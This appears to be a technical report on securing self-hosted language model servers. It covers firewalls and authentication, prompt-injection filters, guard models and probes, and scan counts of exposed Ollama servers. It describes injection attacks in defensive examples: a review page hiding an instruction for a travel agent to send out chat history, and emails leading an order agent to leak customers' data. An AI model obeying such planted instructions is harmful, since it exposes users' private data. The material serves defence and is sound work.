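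The number of completed items is a poor measure of how safe the server is. Either of the first two items would keep strangers off the port, but if the firm skipped both and completed the other eight, it could report 80% compliance while anyone on the internet could still use its server. Completing only the first two would keep strangers out but would not stop the malicious email from working.

The firm could also tick the first item and still leave the port open, because Docker may route traffic around a ufw rule. Authentication would then be the only barrier. If the firewall works, adding authentication mainly protects against people and infected computers inside the permitted network.

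Encrypting the stored weights helps if someone steals the disk, which is a more realistic worry for the guidance's original readers. It doesn't stop a stranger from asking the running server for text or telling it to upload the model, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Similarly, encrypted connections protect messages between the firm and its server but don't prevent an outsider from opening an encrypted connection of their own.

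The input check helps only where the firm installs it. If it sits inside the agent, it examines incoming emails but misses requests sent directly to port 11434. Request limits are less effective against an attacker who uses many IP addresses, because each address looks like a separate source.

Minimum permissions would reduce the damage from a successful email attack. With a read-only account, the agent could not delete the order records. It could still send a customer's order history to the attacker, because reading orders and sending replies are both parts of its job. Human approval could stop that message if the employee sees the recipient and the full text. OWASP's appendix also ties each approval to the exact details of the action. Otherwise, the agent could send a different message from the one the employee approved.

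### Lists for people, programs and auditors

A person working through a checklist can use judgement. The wholesaler's administrator knows that the agent only needs to read orders, which no general-purpose scanner could tell from the database settings. But people also answer from memory, so an administrator who set up a firewall last year may tick the box without testing the port.

A program tests the actual state of the machine and can repeat the test every hour. OpenClaw's audit command is one example, and OWASP suggests building AISVS requirements into the automatic tests that developers run whenever they change their code. A simple version for the Nginx configuration described earlier needs two commands, run from a computer outside the firm's network:

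```
curl -s -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code}\n' https://models.example.com/api/chat
curl -m 5 http://models.example.com:11434/api/tags
```

The first command should print 401, the HTTP status code for a request without a valid login. The second tries to reach Ollama directly and should get no answer. A script can alert the administrator if either result changes. These tests would catch the wholesaler's open port within an hour, but they can't show whether an employee reads messages before approving them.

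OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which another party donated in 2026. The OWASP GenAI Security Project describes the standard as extending its guidance towards enforcement while an agent is running. Unlike a scheduled test, enforcement can block a forbidden action before it happens.

An auditor can give outsiders assurance about a company's security. HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' security, offers an AI certification that customers can rely on without inspecting the server themselves. Its topics include restricting access to the model, encrypting its traffic, logging its inputs and outputs, and keeping an inventory of AI systems. The inventory matters because an auditor is unlikely to examine a server that the company has lost track of.

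Much of an audit may concern documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to check that a company has policies for each cloud environment and has formally documented its logging. The matching control requires a review of the audit policies at least once a year. A company could meet all these requirements and still have a container that an employee opened to the internet last week. Beard, a consultant at the assurance firm LRQA, argues that documents alone don't prove that controls work, and he advises companies not to treat AISVS as an annual exercise. LRQA sells security testing, so it benefits from this advice, but the wholesaler's firewall supports his argument.

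### Evidence that the lists reduce incidents

The seven agencies write that an organisation taking their steps "can significantly reduce the risks involved". They cite other guidance for many individual practices but give no figures for incidents before and after anyone adopted the practices.

Agreement between lists is also weak evidence, because the lists draw on one another. The joint guidance cites an OWASP checklist and Google's security framework for AI, and HITRUST links a draft requirement to frameworks from Google, Databricks and Snowflake. Five lists that recommend the same control may reflect a single expert judgement.

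OWASP has gone furthest in using incident data. For the 2026 Top 10, it weighted a vote of practitioners at 75% and records of real incidents at 25%, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The records covered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. They help show which risks cause recorded harm, but not whether organisations that follow OWASP's advice suffer less harm.

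Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incident records alone. OWASP says that "teams fight injection hard", so few successful attacks reach public databases. If so, the low count would be indirect evidence that defences work.

Other explanations are also plausible. Victims may not notice a prompt injection, or they may report the resulting leak as sensitive information disclosure. Attackers may also prefer easier methods, such as looking for servers without passwords. Telling these explanations apart would require counts of blocked attempts or a comparison of defended and undefended applications. Even if the defences clearly worked, that would not show that the list was responsible, since many teams might have installed them without it.

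## How add-on filters work

Every add-on filter takes a piece of text, or the main model's internal state, and produces a verdict that separate code then acts on. Some filters are small enough to run on a laptop, while others are larger than many of the models they check.

### Small text classifiers

Meta publishes Prompt Guard 2 in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for their millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The classifier first splits the text into tokens, the short fragments that language models process. It then computes two numbers, *m* for "malicious" and *b* for "benign", and converts them into a probability:

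*p*(malicious) = e^*m* / (e^*m* + e^*b*)

If *m* is 2 and *b* is −1, the probability is about 0.95. The application compares this score with a threshold, such as 0.5, and treats text that scores higher as an attack. In Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and an order to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000. The classifier produces only a score, so an instruction hidden in the text can't make it write something else, but an attacker may still find wording that scores low.

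Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* defines a malicious prompt narrowly, as one that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it could cause harm. By that definition, a question about building a bomb is benign, but a joke telling a chatbot to forget its instructions and talk like a pirate is malicious. The previous version of the filter also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta found that category too broad to be useful. An email that politely asks the wholesaler's agent to send over a customer's order history might therefore pass the filter, because it doesn't ask the agent to override anything.

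The classifier can process up to 512 tokens at once, or a few hundred English words. Meta advises developers to split longer documents into segments and scan them in parallel. The 86M model handles several languages, while the 22M model is built on a model trained mainly on English.

Meta trained both on public collections of harmless web text, ordinary prompts and known attacks, then added synthetic attacks and examples from people who tested earlier versions. It also changed the training objective to penalise extreme confidence about harmless examples. Without this change, a classifier can learn what the harmless text in its training set looks like and raise false alarms on harmless text from elsewhere.

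### Guard models with a list of harms

A guard model looks for harmful content as well as, or instead of, attack phrases. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced Meta's first guard model, explained that developers of such a model need a list of risks and guidelines on what is acceptable for each one.

Llama Guard 4, a later version with 12 billion parameters, checks conversations against 14 categories of harmful content. Thirteen come from a standard list by the industry group MLCommons, including violent crimes, privacy and indiscriminate weapons, and Meta added abuse of code-running tools. The application puts the conversation into a template that lists the categories, and the model generates a verdict as text. In an example from Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a question about making a bomb produces two lines, "unsafe" and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons. Meta directs developers who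 want to detect prompt attacks to Prompt Guard instead.

The standard categories don't suit every application. One covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so a law firm's chatbot could trigger it by giving legal advice. Operators can put their own description of each category in the template, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. However, rewording a category doesn't give the model new facts. Detecting defamation and election misinformation depends on knowledge of current events, and the model has no information about events after its training.

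Llama Guard's training data combined text written by expert annotators, translations and images, with about three text-only examples for each one with an image. Like any language model, it can be vulnerable to prompt injection.

### Guard models that apply the operator's policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no fixed list of harms. The operator writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether a piece of text violates it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The wholesaler could check its agent's outgoing emails with a policy like this:

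```
# Customer emails

INSTRUCTIONS
Return exactly one character: 0 or 1.

DEFINITIONS
Order data: names, addresses, prices and dates from the order database.

VIOLATES (1)
The email contains order data about anyone except its recipient.

SAFE (0)
The email contains only the recipient's own order data, or none.

EXAMPLES
To J. Patel: "Your March order shipped today."          0
To J. Patel: "Attached are the orders for every customer."  1
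```

The application sends the policy as the standing instructions and the email as the text to classify. It also has to include who the recipient is and which orders are theirs, because the guard model can't look that up. Neither Prompt Guard nor Llama Guard has a rule this specific to one firm.

A real policy would be longer. OpenAI's early tests suggest 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000. OpenAI advises against words such as "usually", which leave the boundary unclear. It also found that adding more policies to the same request slightly reduces accuracy. The operator can ask the model for a single digit, the name of the violated rule or a short explanation. An explanation helps a person review the decision but doesn't prove that the decision is right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns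 that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including claims that don't match the policy.

The main advantage is that an operator can change a rule by editing a sentence, without retraining anything. But OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that reasoning takes time.

### Probes inside the main model

A probe uses the main model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes text. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe adds very little computation because the main model has already processed the text.

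Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, built a simple one for Llama 3.1 8B. It takes the activations from the model's last layer at the final token of the user's message, a list **h** of 4,096 numbers. Training finds a weight for each number and one constant, *b*, and the probability of an attack is:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

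A probe can also monitor an answer while the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. It uses activations from every layer and produces a new score after each token. A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer, so the researchers average scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and use a similar running average afterwards.

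Each training label applied to a whole conversation, which caused another problem. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe's score for that sentence towards 50%, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The probe could then give the opening a low score without a penalty, but training heavily penalised a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation. The conversations were synthetic, and a larger classifier supplied a probability of harm for each one. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

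A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so an operator who switches to a new model needs a new probe. Its policy is also usually fixed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists as future work probes that operators could adjust with a written instruction and tests against models that try to evade monitoring.

Self-hosters have the weights, so they could build a probe, but they would have to modify their serving software, which normally returns text and not activations. Fomin suggests running a small open-weight model alongside the main one and attaching the probe to that.

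### Setting a threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Fomin tested the Llama probe at two settings on kinds of data it had not seen in training:

| Threshold | Jailbreaks flagged | Prompt injections in outside content flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.2% | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 59.5% | 53.1% | 3.7% |

The higher threshold removed nearly half of the false alarms but missed about 12 to 14 more attacks in every hundred. Which setting is better depends on the application. On a customer chat page, wrongly blocking 7% of questions would probably do more to annoy customers than to protect the firm. An agent that can send money might justify that many interruptions, especially if a person can quickly approve the harmless cases.

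A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that 90% of texts with that score are attacks, so operators can choose a threshold more reliably by testing the filter on harmless text. For example, a firm that will tolerate false alarms on 0.1% of harmless messages could score 10,000 of them and set the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. It would then measure recall on a separate set of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds at the same 0.1% rate using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

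A small firm may not have enough data for this. With 1,000 messages, a 0.1% rate depends on a single message. Using a public collection avoids that problem but assumes that the firm's customers write like the people in it. Splitting documents also causes more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and the errors are independent, it will flag about 9.6% of harmless ten-segment documents (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

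Guard models are harder to adjust. Llama Guard returns a verdict but no score, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. If the serving software provides token probabilities, an operator can use the probability of the word "unsafe" as a score. Otherwise, the main option is to rewrite the categories, which has less predictable effects.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a fast check on everything and sends only suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to another check rather than a refusal.

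In an early version of Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of conversations to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, or 57% less than running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of the 0.43 units. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced that stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. By the same calculation, the new cascade uses about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier amount, which matches the reduction they reported.

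The first stage also limits what the cascade can catch. If it flags 95% of attacks and the second stage catches 90% of those, overall recall is 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage would raise that to only 95%, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. In the version with a probe, they combined the scores from the probe and the external classifier in the final decision, giving the probe slightly more weight. The two tended to make different mistakes, so together they did better than either one alone.

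The first stage can look for risky topics rather than attacks. In OpenAI's internal system, small classifiers identify text on topics such as biology, and a reasoning model examines only that text. *MCP-Guard* (2025) starts with fixed patterns that match suspicious database commands or the names of folders where people keep login keys. Pattern matching takes very little time, but it finds only wording that the patterns' author anticipated.

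### Where filters sit

A filter can miss an obvious attack if nobody connects it to the part of the application where the attack appears:

| Position | What a filter can catch there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Jailbreaks and harmful requests, before the main model runs | Instructions that arrive later through tools |
| Retrieved content and tool results | Hidden instructions, before the main model reads them | Instructions that look like ordinary content |
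| Reasoning and planned actions | An agent straying from its user's goal | Harmful actions that fit the goal |
| Final output | Harmful text, whatever prompt produced it | Actions the agent has already taken |

Filtering the user's message saves computing time, but it blocks some requests that the model would have handled safely. A parent who asks how many painkillers are dangerous for a child could trigger an input filter, even if the model would have given good medical advice. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced harmful answers more than output filtering did but caused more refusals.

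An output filter works better when it also has the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that some harmful answers look benign on their own, so they replaced separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This increased the compute needed for filtering by about 50%, which is one reason they then turned to cascades.

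LlamaFirewall combines filters at several of these positions. Its components are Prompt Guard 2, AlignmentCheck and CodeShield. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to compare an agent's reasoning with the user's goal, and CodeShield analyses code for known weaknesses without running it. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* also describes a layer for custom patterns, which a developer might use to find passwords in an answer.

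Meta illustrates the first two components with a travel-planning agent. The user asks for a beach holiday, and the agent opens a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to another website. Prompt Guard scans the page before the agent reads it. If it detects the attack, LlamaFirewall drops the page and the agent continues without it. If Prompt Guard misses the attack, the agent may start summarising the user's earlier conversations. This is unrelated to planning a holiday, so AlignmentCheck should detect the change and stop the agent before it sends the data.

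CodeShield scans code for security weaknesses. In Meta's other example, a coding agent copies a popular but insecure database query from a website. Nobody planted the mistake and the page contains no instruction, so Prompt Guard has nothing to detect. The agent is also doing what its user asked. CodeShield rejects the query, and the agent rewrites it until it passes.

None of the three filters would necessarily stop every harmful action by the wholesaler's agent. For example, a fraudster could email a normal-looking request for a copy of "my" last order and give another customer's name. The email has no attack phrase, replying to order questions is the agent's job, and no code is involved. Checking the sender's address against the customer record would work better than any of these filters.

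A developer can also leave a gap by copying the documentation. The basic example in PyPI's *LlamaFirewall*, the package's page on a public index of Python software, begins like this:

```
llamafirewall = LlamaFirewall(
    scanners={
        Role.USER: [ScannerType.PROMPT_GUARD],
    }
)
```

This demonstration applies Prompt Guard to messages from the user. It's a reasonable first example, but an email agent with only this check would leave incoming emails unscanned, and a prompt injection is most likely to arrive in those emails.

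AlignmentCheck also weakens privacy, which is a common reason to self-host. Under the setup instructions, the operator supplies a key to Together, a company that runs models on its own servers, so the agent's conversations leave the operator's machine. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe AlignmentCheck as "still experimental" but also report that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

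### What happens after a flag

LlamaFirewall returns a decision to allow or block, a reason and a score, and the developer's code has to act on them. An operator has four main choices:

- **Block.** The application refuses the request, drops the web page or stops the agent. This prevents the most harm, but a false alarm also stops legitimate work.
- **Redact.** The application removes the suspicious part, such as a password in an answer, and keeps the rest. This works when the filter can identify exactly which words are the problem, and a single score for a whole page can't do that.
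- **Warn.** The application shows the user or an employee what it found and asks whether to continue. People may start approving everything if most warnings are false.
- **Log.** The application continues and records the event, which lets an operator measure false alarms before turning on blocking.

Operators can combine these responses by setting two thresholds. The wholesaler might block emails that score above 0.95, send those between 0.5 and 0.95 to an employee, and log everything else. OpenAI recommends sending ambiguous cases to human reviewers.

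How much a filter can block depends on when it checks the answer. A filter that waits for the complete answer can block all of it but makes the user wait, while one that checks the answer as it appears can cut it off only after the user has read the beginning. OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning model asynchronously, so the conversation continues during the check. That may be acceptable for a chat service that can close an abusive account later, but an agent could send an email before the check is finished.

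### Time and memory

The cost of a filter varies widely with its design. The figures below come from tests on different data-centre graphics cards and texts, so only large differences between rows are meaningful:

| Filter | Time per check | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 9 to 19 ms | 1 to 2 GB |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 9 to 92 ms | 1 to 2 GB |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | About 60 to 150 ms | About 16 GB |
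| Llama Guard 4, 12B | Usually 160 to 280 ms | About 24 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Varies with the amount of reasoning | 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Varies with the amount of reasoning | One 80 GB card |

Meta measured the slower Prompt Guard times on an A100 card with a full 512 tokens. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports the faster times, measured on a newer H100 card with a standard set of test prompts. Most of the Llama Guard times come from *BabelSafe* (2026), which compared filters across several languages. The Llama Guard memory figures assume two bytes per parameter and leave out working space. The figures for OpenAI's models come from the model cards *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* and *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

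A fairly large guard model can be fast if it is well engineered. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one in commercial use that generates a single token, "allow" or "block", and reuses the computation for instructions that every request shares. Half of its checks finished within about 25 milliseconds and 90% within about 61. Typical times can hide slow checks, though. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a small filter on an older T4 GPU and measured a typical time of 41 milliseconds, but one check in a hundred took 326 milliseconds or longer.

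*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites an experiment by Sreedhar and colleagues in which unrestricted reasoning increased a guard model's response time by 171%. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence reduced the increase to 35%.

With agents, the delay recurs at each tool call. *StepGuard* (2026) took about 0.6 seconds per check and ran about four times per task, adding 2.5 seconds. That was only 7% of the total, because the tasks themselves took around 35 seconds.

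A simple probe adds almost no time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token, while even a small external language model needs about 8 billion. More elaborate monitors of internal states lose some of this advantage. *ADTGuard* (2026) added 2.3 milliseconds per token to a model with 8 billion parameters, or about 2.4 seconds over an answer of 1,024 tokens.

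For a small self-hoster, memory is probably a bigger obstacle than time. Few people would notice an extra fifth of a second before an answer that takes ten seconds to write. But Llama Guard 4 needs about as much memory as a high-end consumer graphics card has, so the self-hoster might have to buy a second card or choose a smaller chat model. Prompt Guard is small enough to run on almost any hardware. Large providers need extra computing power too, and OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total to safety reasoning in some launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

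### Who can switch a filter off

On a hosted service, the provider runs the filter on its own machines. Customers send and receive text, so they can try different wording but can't delete the filter, change its threshold or skip it. Anthropic's cascade protects its Claude models this way, and the cascade's probe uses activations that never leave the company's servers.

A filter that ships with open weights is a separate download called by a few lines of code, and the operator can remove both without affecting the model. Meta offers Llama Guard 4 both as weights and through a hosted moderation service, but an operator who runs their own model and uses the hosted version can still remove the call to it. Building the filter into the serving software would not stop the operator from removing or bypassing it, because they could modify the software or use a different program.

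An add-on filter on a self-hosted model can therefore protect a willing operator from other people. Neither an employee who uses the chat page nor someone who emails a hidden instruction to the wholesaler can turn off the wholesaler's filter, but an intruder who takes over the machine can. Operators may also switch a filter off for innocent reasons, such as a week of false alarms or a shortage of memory.

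Some companies run filters for websites they don't own. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* describes a service that uses Llama Guard to check prompts on Cloudflare's network before they reach a customer's model. The customer can disable the filter, but visitors can't. It checks only traffic that passes through Cloudflare, so anyone who finds the model server's address and can connect to it directly avoids the filter.

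## Internet scans of exposed servers

Model servers are easy to find with FOFA, Shodan and Censys, which are search engines for machines on the internet. They try to connect to public addresses and record any replies. Ollama replies to a web browser with "Ollama is running", so researchers and attackers can both find thousands of servers by searching for that phrase or for Ollama's usual port.

A match in one of these lists shows only that something at the address looked like Ollama when the search engine last scanned it. To find out whether a server is open, researchers have to send it a request without logging in. Published counts of Ollama servers differ by a factor of more than 100, largely because some researchers count matches, some count servers that answered, and some add up everything they saw over many months. Scans also miss most servers that are reachable only over IPv6, because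 there are too many IPv6 addresses to try them all.

### Response rates by framework

Hou and colleagues made the broadest count. They searched FOFA for 15 frameworks and had found 320,102 public services by 20 April 2025, almost half of them running Ollama. They checked samples by hand and estimated that 2.8% of matches were false. They then collected 158 request addresses from the frameworks' documentation and tried them without logging in. An earlier version of the study, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used samples of no more than 384 servers per framework. The table gives the 2026 results as a share of all matches, with the preprint's shares for comparison:

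| Framework | Matches | Responded | Share | Share in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 22,831 | 14.7% | 80.5% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 7 | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Jan | 28,445 | 523 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| NextChat | 25,883 | 18 | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 1,626 | 6.6% | 14.0% |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 871 | 5.7% | 11.2% |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 6 | 0.06% | 16.2% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 19 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
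| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 319 | 7.5% | 10.2% |
| GPT4All | 2,572 | 81 | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Text Generation Web UI | 2,051 | 6 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 4 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Llamafile | 39 | 4 | 10.3% | 80.6% |

The researchers left out two of the 15 frameworks, FastAPI and AnythingLLM, because their request addresses vary too much between installations to compare.

A server can respond to a scan without being open to abuse. Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running code, asks for a password or token by default. Its 6.6% figure comes from an address that returns the version number to anyone. None of the 19 addresses for files and running sessions worked on any server.

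The Ollama figures need similar care. About 22,500 servers returned their version number and 7,001 listed their installed models, but only 300 responded at the chat address. Hou and colleagues sent only harmless, read-only requests, so the other servers might still have answered a real chat request, which has to name an installed model.

Some of the matches may not be model servers. One domain, nellasushi.es, accounts for 6,206 matches across eight frameworks, all behind two IP addresses. That domain and eight similar ones account for 47% of the matches for ComfyUI, an image-generation program, and 53% of those for llama.cpp. Hou and colleagues suspect automated hosting from ready-made copies. Decoy servers or web servers that give the same reply to every request could produce the same pattern.

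The matches for Jan, a desktop chat program, look doubtful for another reason. Jan's own server uses port 1337, but 28,421 of the 28,445 matches were on port 443, the usual port for encrypted websites. The researchers' search criteria included "Jan" in a page's title, which could also match the home page of somebody called Jan. If many matches are false, the response rates for those frameworks are too low.

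### Four figures for Ollama

The study's two versions contain four response rates for Ollama:

| Responded | Out of | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 309 | 384 | 80.5% | The preprint's sample |
| 309 | 877 | 35.2% | The published paper's sample, with every reply |
| 134 | 877 | 15.3% | The same sample, without generic replies |
| 22,831 | 155,423 | 14.7% | All Ollama matches |

The published abstract gives the rate as 35%, while the introduction gives it as "over 10%". The abstract also describes the 35% as a share of requests, although the results section counts servers. More than half of the 309 replies were generic text with no useful information, which the researchers call template responses. The researchers suggest that default settings or defences against automated scanning may have produced these responses.

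The sample of 384 follows from a standard formula. To estimate a share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence and no advance knowledge of the answer, researchers need:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

The published paper describes the same formula but reports a sample of 877. The number of responses stayed at 309, so the drop from 80% to 35% comes entirely from the larger denominator. The 14.7% figure is the best of the four because it covers every match and agrees, within sampling error, with the 15.3% from the sample.

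Other results changed between the preprint and the published paper in ways that sampling can't explain. In the preprint, 29 of 36 Llamafile servers responded, but in the published paper only 4 of 39 did. Those 39 were the entire population, so either most of the servers had closed in the meantime or the researchers had changed what they counted as a response. The Ollama results by address also reversed, with the share of servers responding at the chat address falling from 57% to 0.2% and the share giving their version rising from 2% to 14%.

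Some of the published figures also conflict. Hou and colleagues report that 10.5% of ComfyUI servers revealed their work history, but that only 5.7% responded at all. The large differences between frameworks may well be real, but the small ones are not worth interpreting.

### Why the totals disagree

SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, but saw 36% of them only once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) were each seen more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all sightings. Xu and colleagues reported a similar total of 152,137 over 362 days at the 2026 Internet Measurement Conference.

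Totals like these can count one machine many times. Home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so a desktop computer that got a new address every week would appear as about 42 hosts over 293 days. The number of servers open on a given day is much smaller than either total.

Honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers, also inflate the counts. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on one day in September, more than half of them in one Amazon network. Over 70% of the hosts in that network offered at least 49 different services, while none at Hetzner, a German hosting company, offered more than 26. Few real servers offer that many services to the public, so Censys suspected honeypots and removed every host with more than 45, which left about 10,600. This crude cut-off would miss a honeypot that imitates only Ollama.

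Honeypots may also explain part of the 155,423 matches in FOFA. Only 32,355 were on Ollama's default port, and about 111,600 were on ports outside the ten most common in the whole dataset. A single machine that imitates Ollama on hundreds of ports would add hundreds of matches. But some real operators also choose unusual ports. After removing suspected honeypots, Censys still found that over a quarter of Ollama servers were not on the default port, and it suspects that some owners were trying to hide them.

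Search engines also differ in which servers they can identify. In the same month as the Censys count, researchers at Cisco Talos found just over 1,100 Ollama servers through Shodan, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online*. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) repeated the search in April 2026 and found more than 25,000. It accepts that Shodan had become better at identifying Ollama but argues that this can't explain a 22-fold increase. The Censys count suggests that better identification could explain most of the increase, since Censys, which checks all 65,535 ports, had already found 21,100 hosts.

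The latest count is from the security company Rapid7, which found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, according to KIberblick. The main figures for Ollama are:

| Source | Date or period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Matches in FOFA | 155,423 |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Matches that responded | 22,831 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
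| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Hosts seen over 100 times | About 23,000 |
| TechRadar | September 2025 | Matches in Shodan | Over 1,100 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | All hosts | 21,100 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Hosts without likely honeypots | 10,600 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers without authentication | 12,269 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Matches in Shodan | Over 25,000 |
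| KIberblick | 10 November 2026 | Open servers | 7,675 |

Probably between 8,000 and 25,000 Ollama servers were open at any one time in 2025 and 2026, and the number is likely near the lower end if decoys are excluded. Counts vary widely even within one country. LeakIX counted 1,364 open servers in Germany in February 2026, and the Shodan search found 3,550 there two months later.

The drop from LeakIX's 12,269 to Rapid7's 7,675 is therefore poor evidence that operators became more careful. Using one scanner throughout is a better way to measure a trend. Censys found that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds grew by 63% in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). That category is much broader than Ollama, and the growth could also mean that more people were running AI software while the same proportion left it exposed.

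### What the scans say about defaults

Ollama has by far the most matches in FOFA despite its loopback default, but this doesn't show that the default fails. Suppose a million computers run Ollama and 12,000 of them (1.2%) are open. If another program with an open default had 50,000 installations and 2,000 open servers, its rate would be 4%, more than three times Ollama's, even though it would have far fewer open servers. Scans don't count private servers, so they can't be used to calculate either rate.

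ComfyUI provides rare direct evidence of how software that is private by default becomes public. It also accepts connections only from its own machine by default (loopback binding), and one of its URLs returns the command that started the program. About 860 servers returned this command to Hou and colleagues. At least 350 of their operators (41%) had overridden the safe default by explicitly telling ComfyUI to listen on every interface. The others may have used a shorter form of the same option, a proxy or a tunnel.

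Comparing Open WebUI with Ollama gives the best evidence that requiring a login helps. Seven of 37,242 Open WebUI matches responded without a login, a rate nearly 800 times lower than Ollama's. People often install the two together, so the difference is probably not due entirely to Open WebUI having more careful operators.

But the other frameworks fit this explanation less well. vLLM requires no login by default, yet only 0.3% of its matches responded. vLLM users may be more likely to work for companies that put a proxy in front of it. Also, 95% of the vLLM matches were on port 443 and only 3% on vLLM's default port, 8000, so the researchers may often have reached a proxy or an ordinary web page.

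Gradio, a tool for building web demonstrations of models, doesn't require a login by default either, but only six of its 9,729 matches responded. Many Gradio servers rejected the requests as badly formed because Gradio expects people to use its web page, so a stranger with a browser might have used the same demonstrations easily. The preprint's rate for Gradio was 16%, which is another reason not to treat the six responses as evidence of good security.

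In a different scan, Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, according to Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*. The company sells a privacy service, which is one reason for caution. A more basic problem is that the scan is most likely to miss the operators who followed the advice best, so the 2% doesn't measure how many operators use a login. A proxy that asks for a password before showing anything also hides the signs that an AI server is behind it, and servers bound to loopback or behind a firewall don't appear at all.

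The scans give some indication of how many exposed servers a better default could reach. LeakIX estimated that about 1,000 of the 12,269 open servers it found ran versions with a serious flaw that Ollama's developers fixed in 2024. The other 92% or so ran newer software, so a safeguard released with that fix could have reached them by February 2026. The safeguard would have to work on machines where the operator had already opened the port. Changing the default address would not affect servers whose saved settings still contain 0.0.0.0, but an update that refused outside connections until the owner set a password would.

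### Databases that changed their defaults

Several popular databases once shipped with open defaults and later tightened them. This provides a rough natural experiment, since researchers could in principle compare exposure before and after each change.

MongoDB's official Linux packages began binding to loopback by default with version 2.6 in 2014, but other installation methods kept the open default until version 3.6 in 2017. Between these releases, two people running the same version could have had different defaults, which matters when interpreting the results.

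Exposure rose after the first stage. John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, counted about 30,000 open MongoDB servers without authentication in July 2015 and at least 35,000 that December. Many of them ran version 3.0, whose packages had the safer default. Matherly concluded that many people were changing the setting and not using a firewall. Some may instead have installed MongoDB from files that still had the old default.

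In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, according to LeakIX. LeakIX describes the change of defaults as a response to damage like this, which is true only of the 2017 change. The official Linux packages had become safer almost three years before the attacks.

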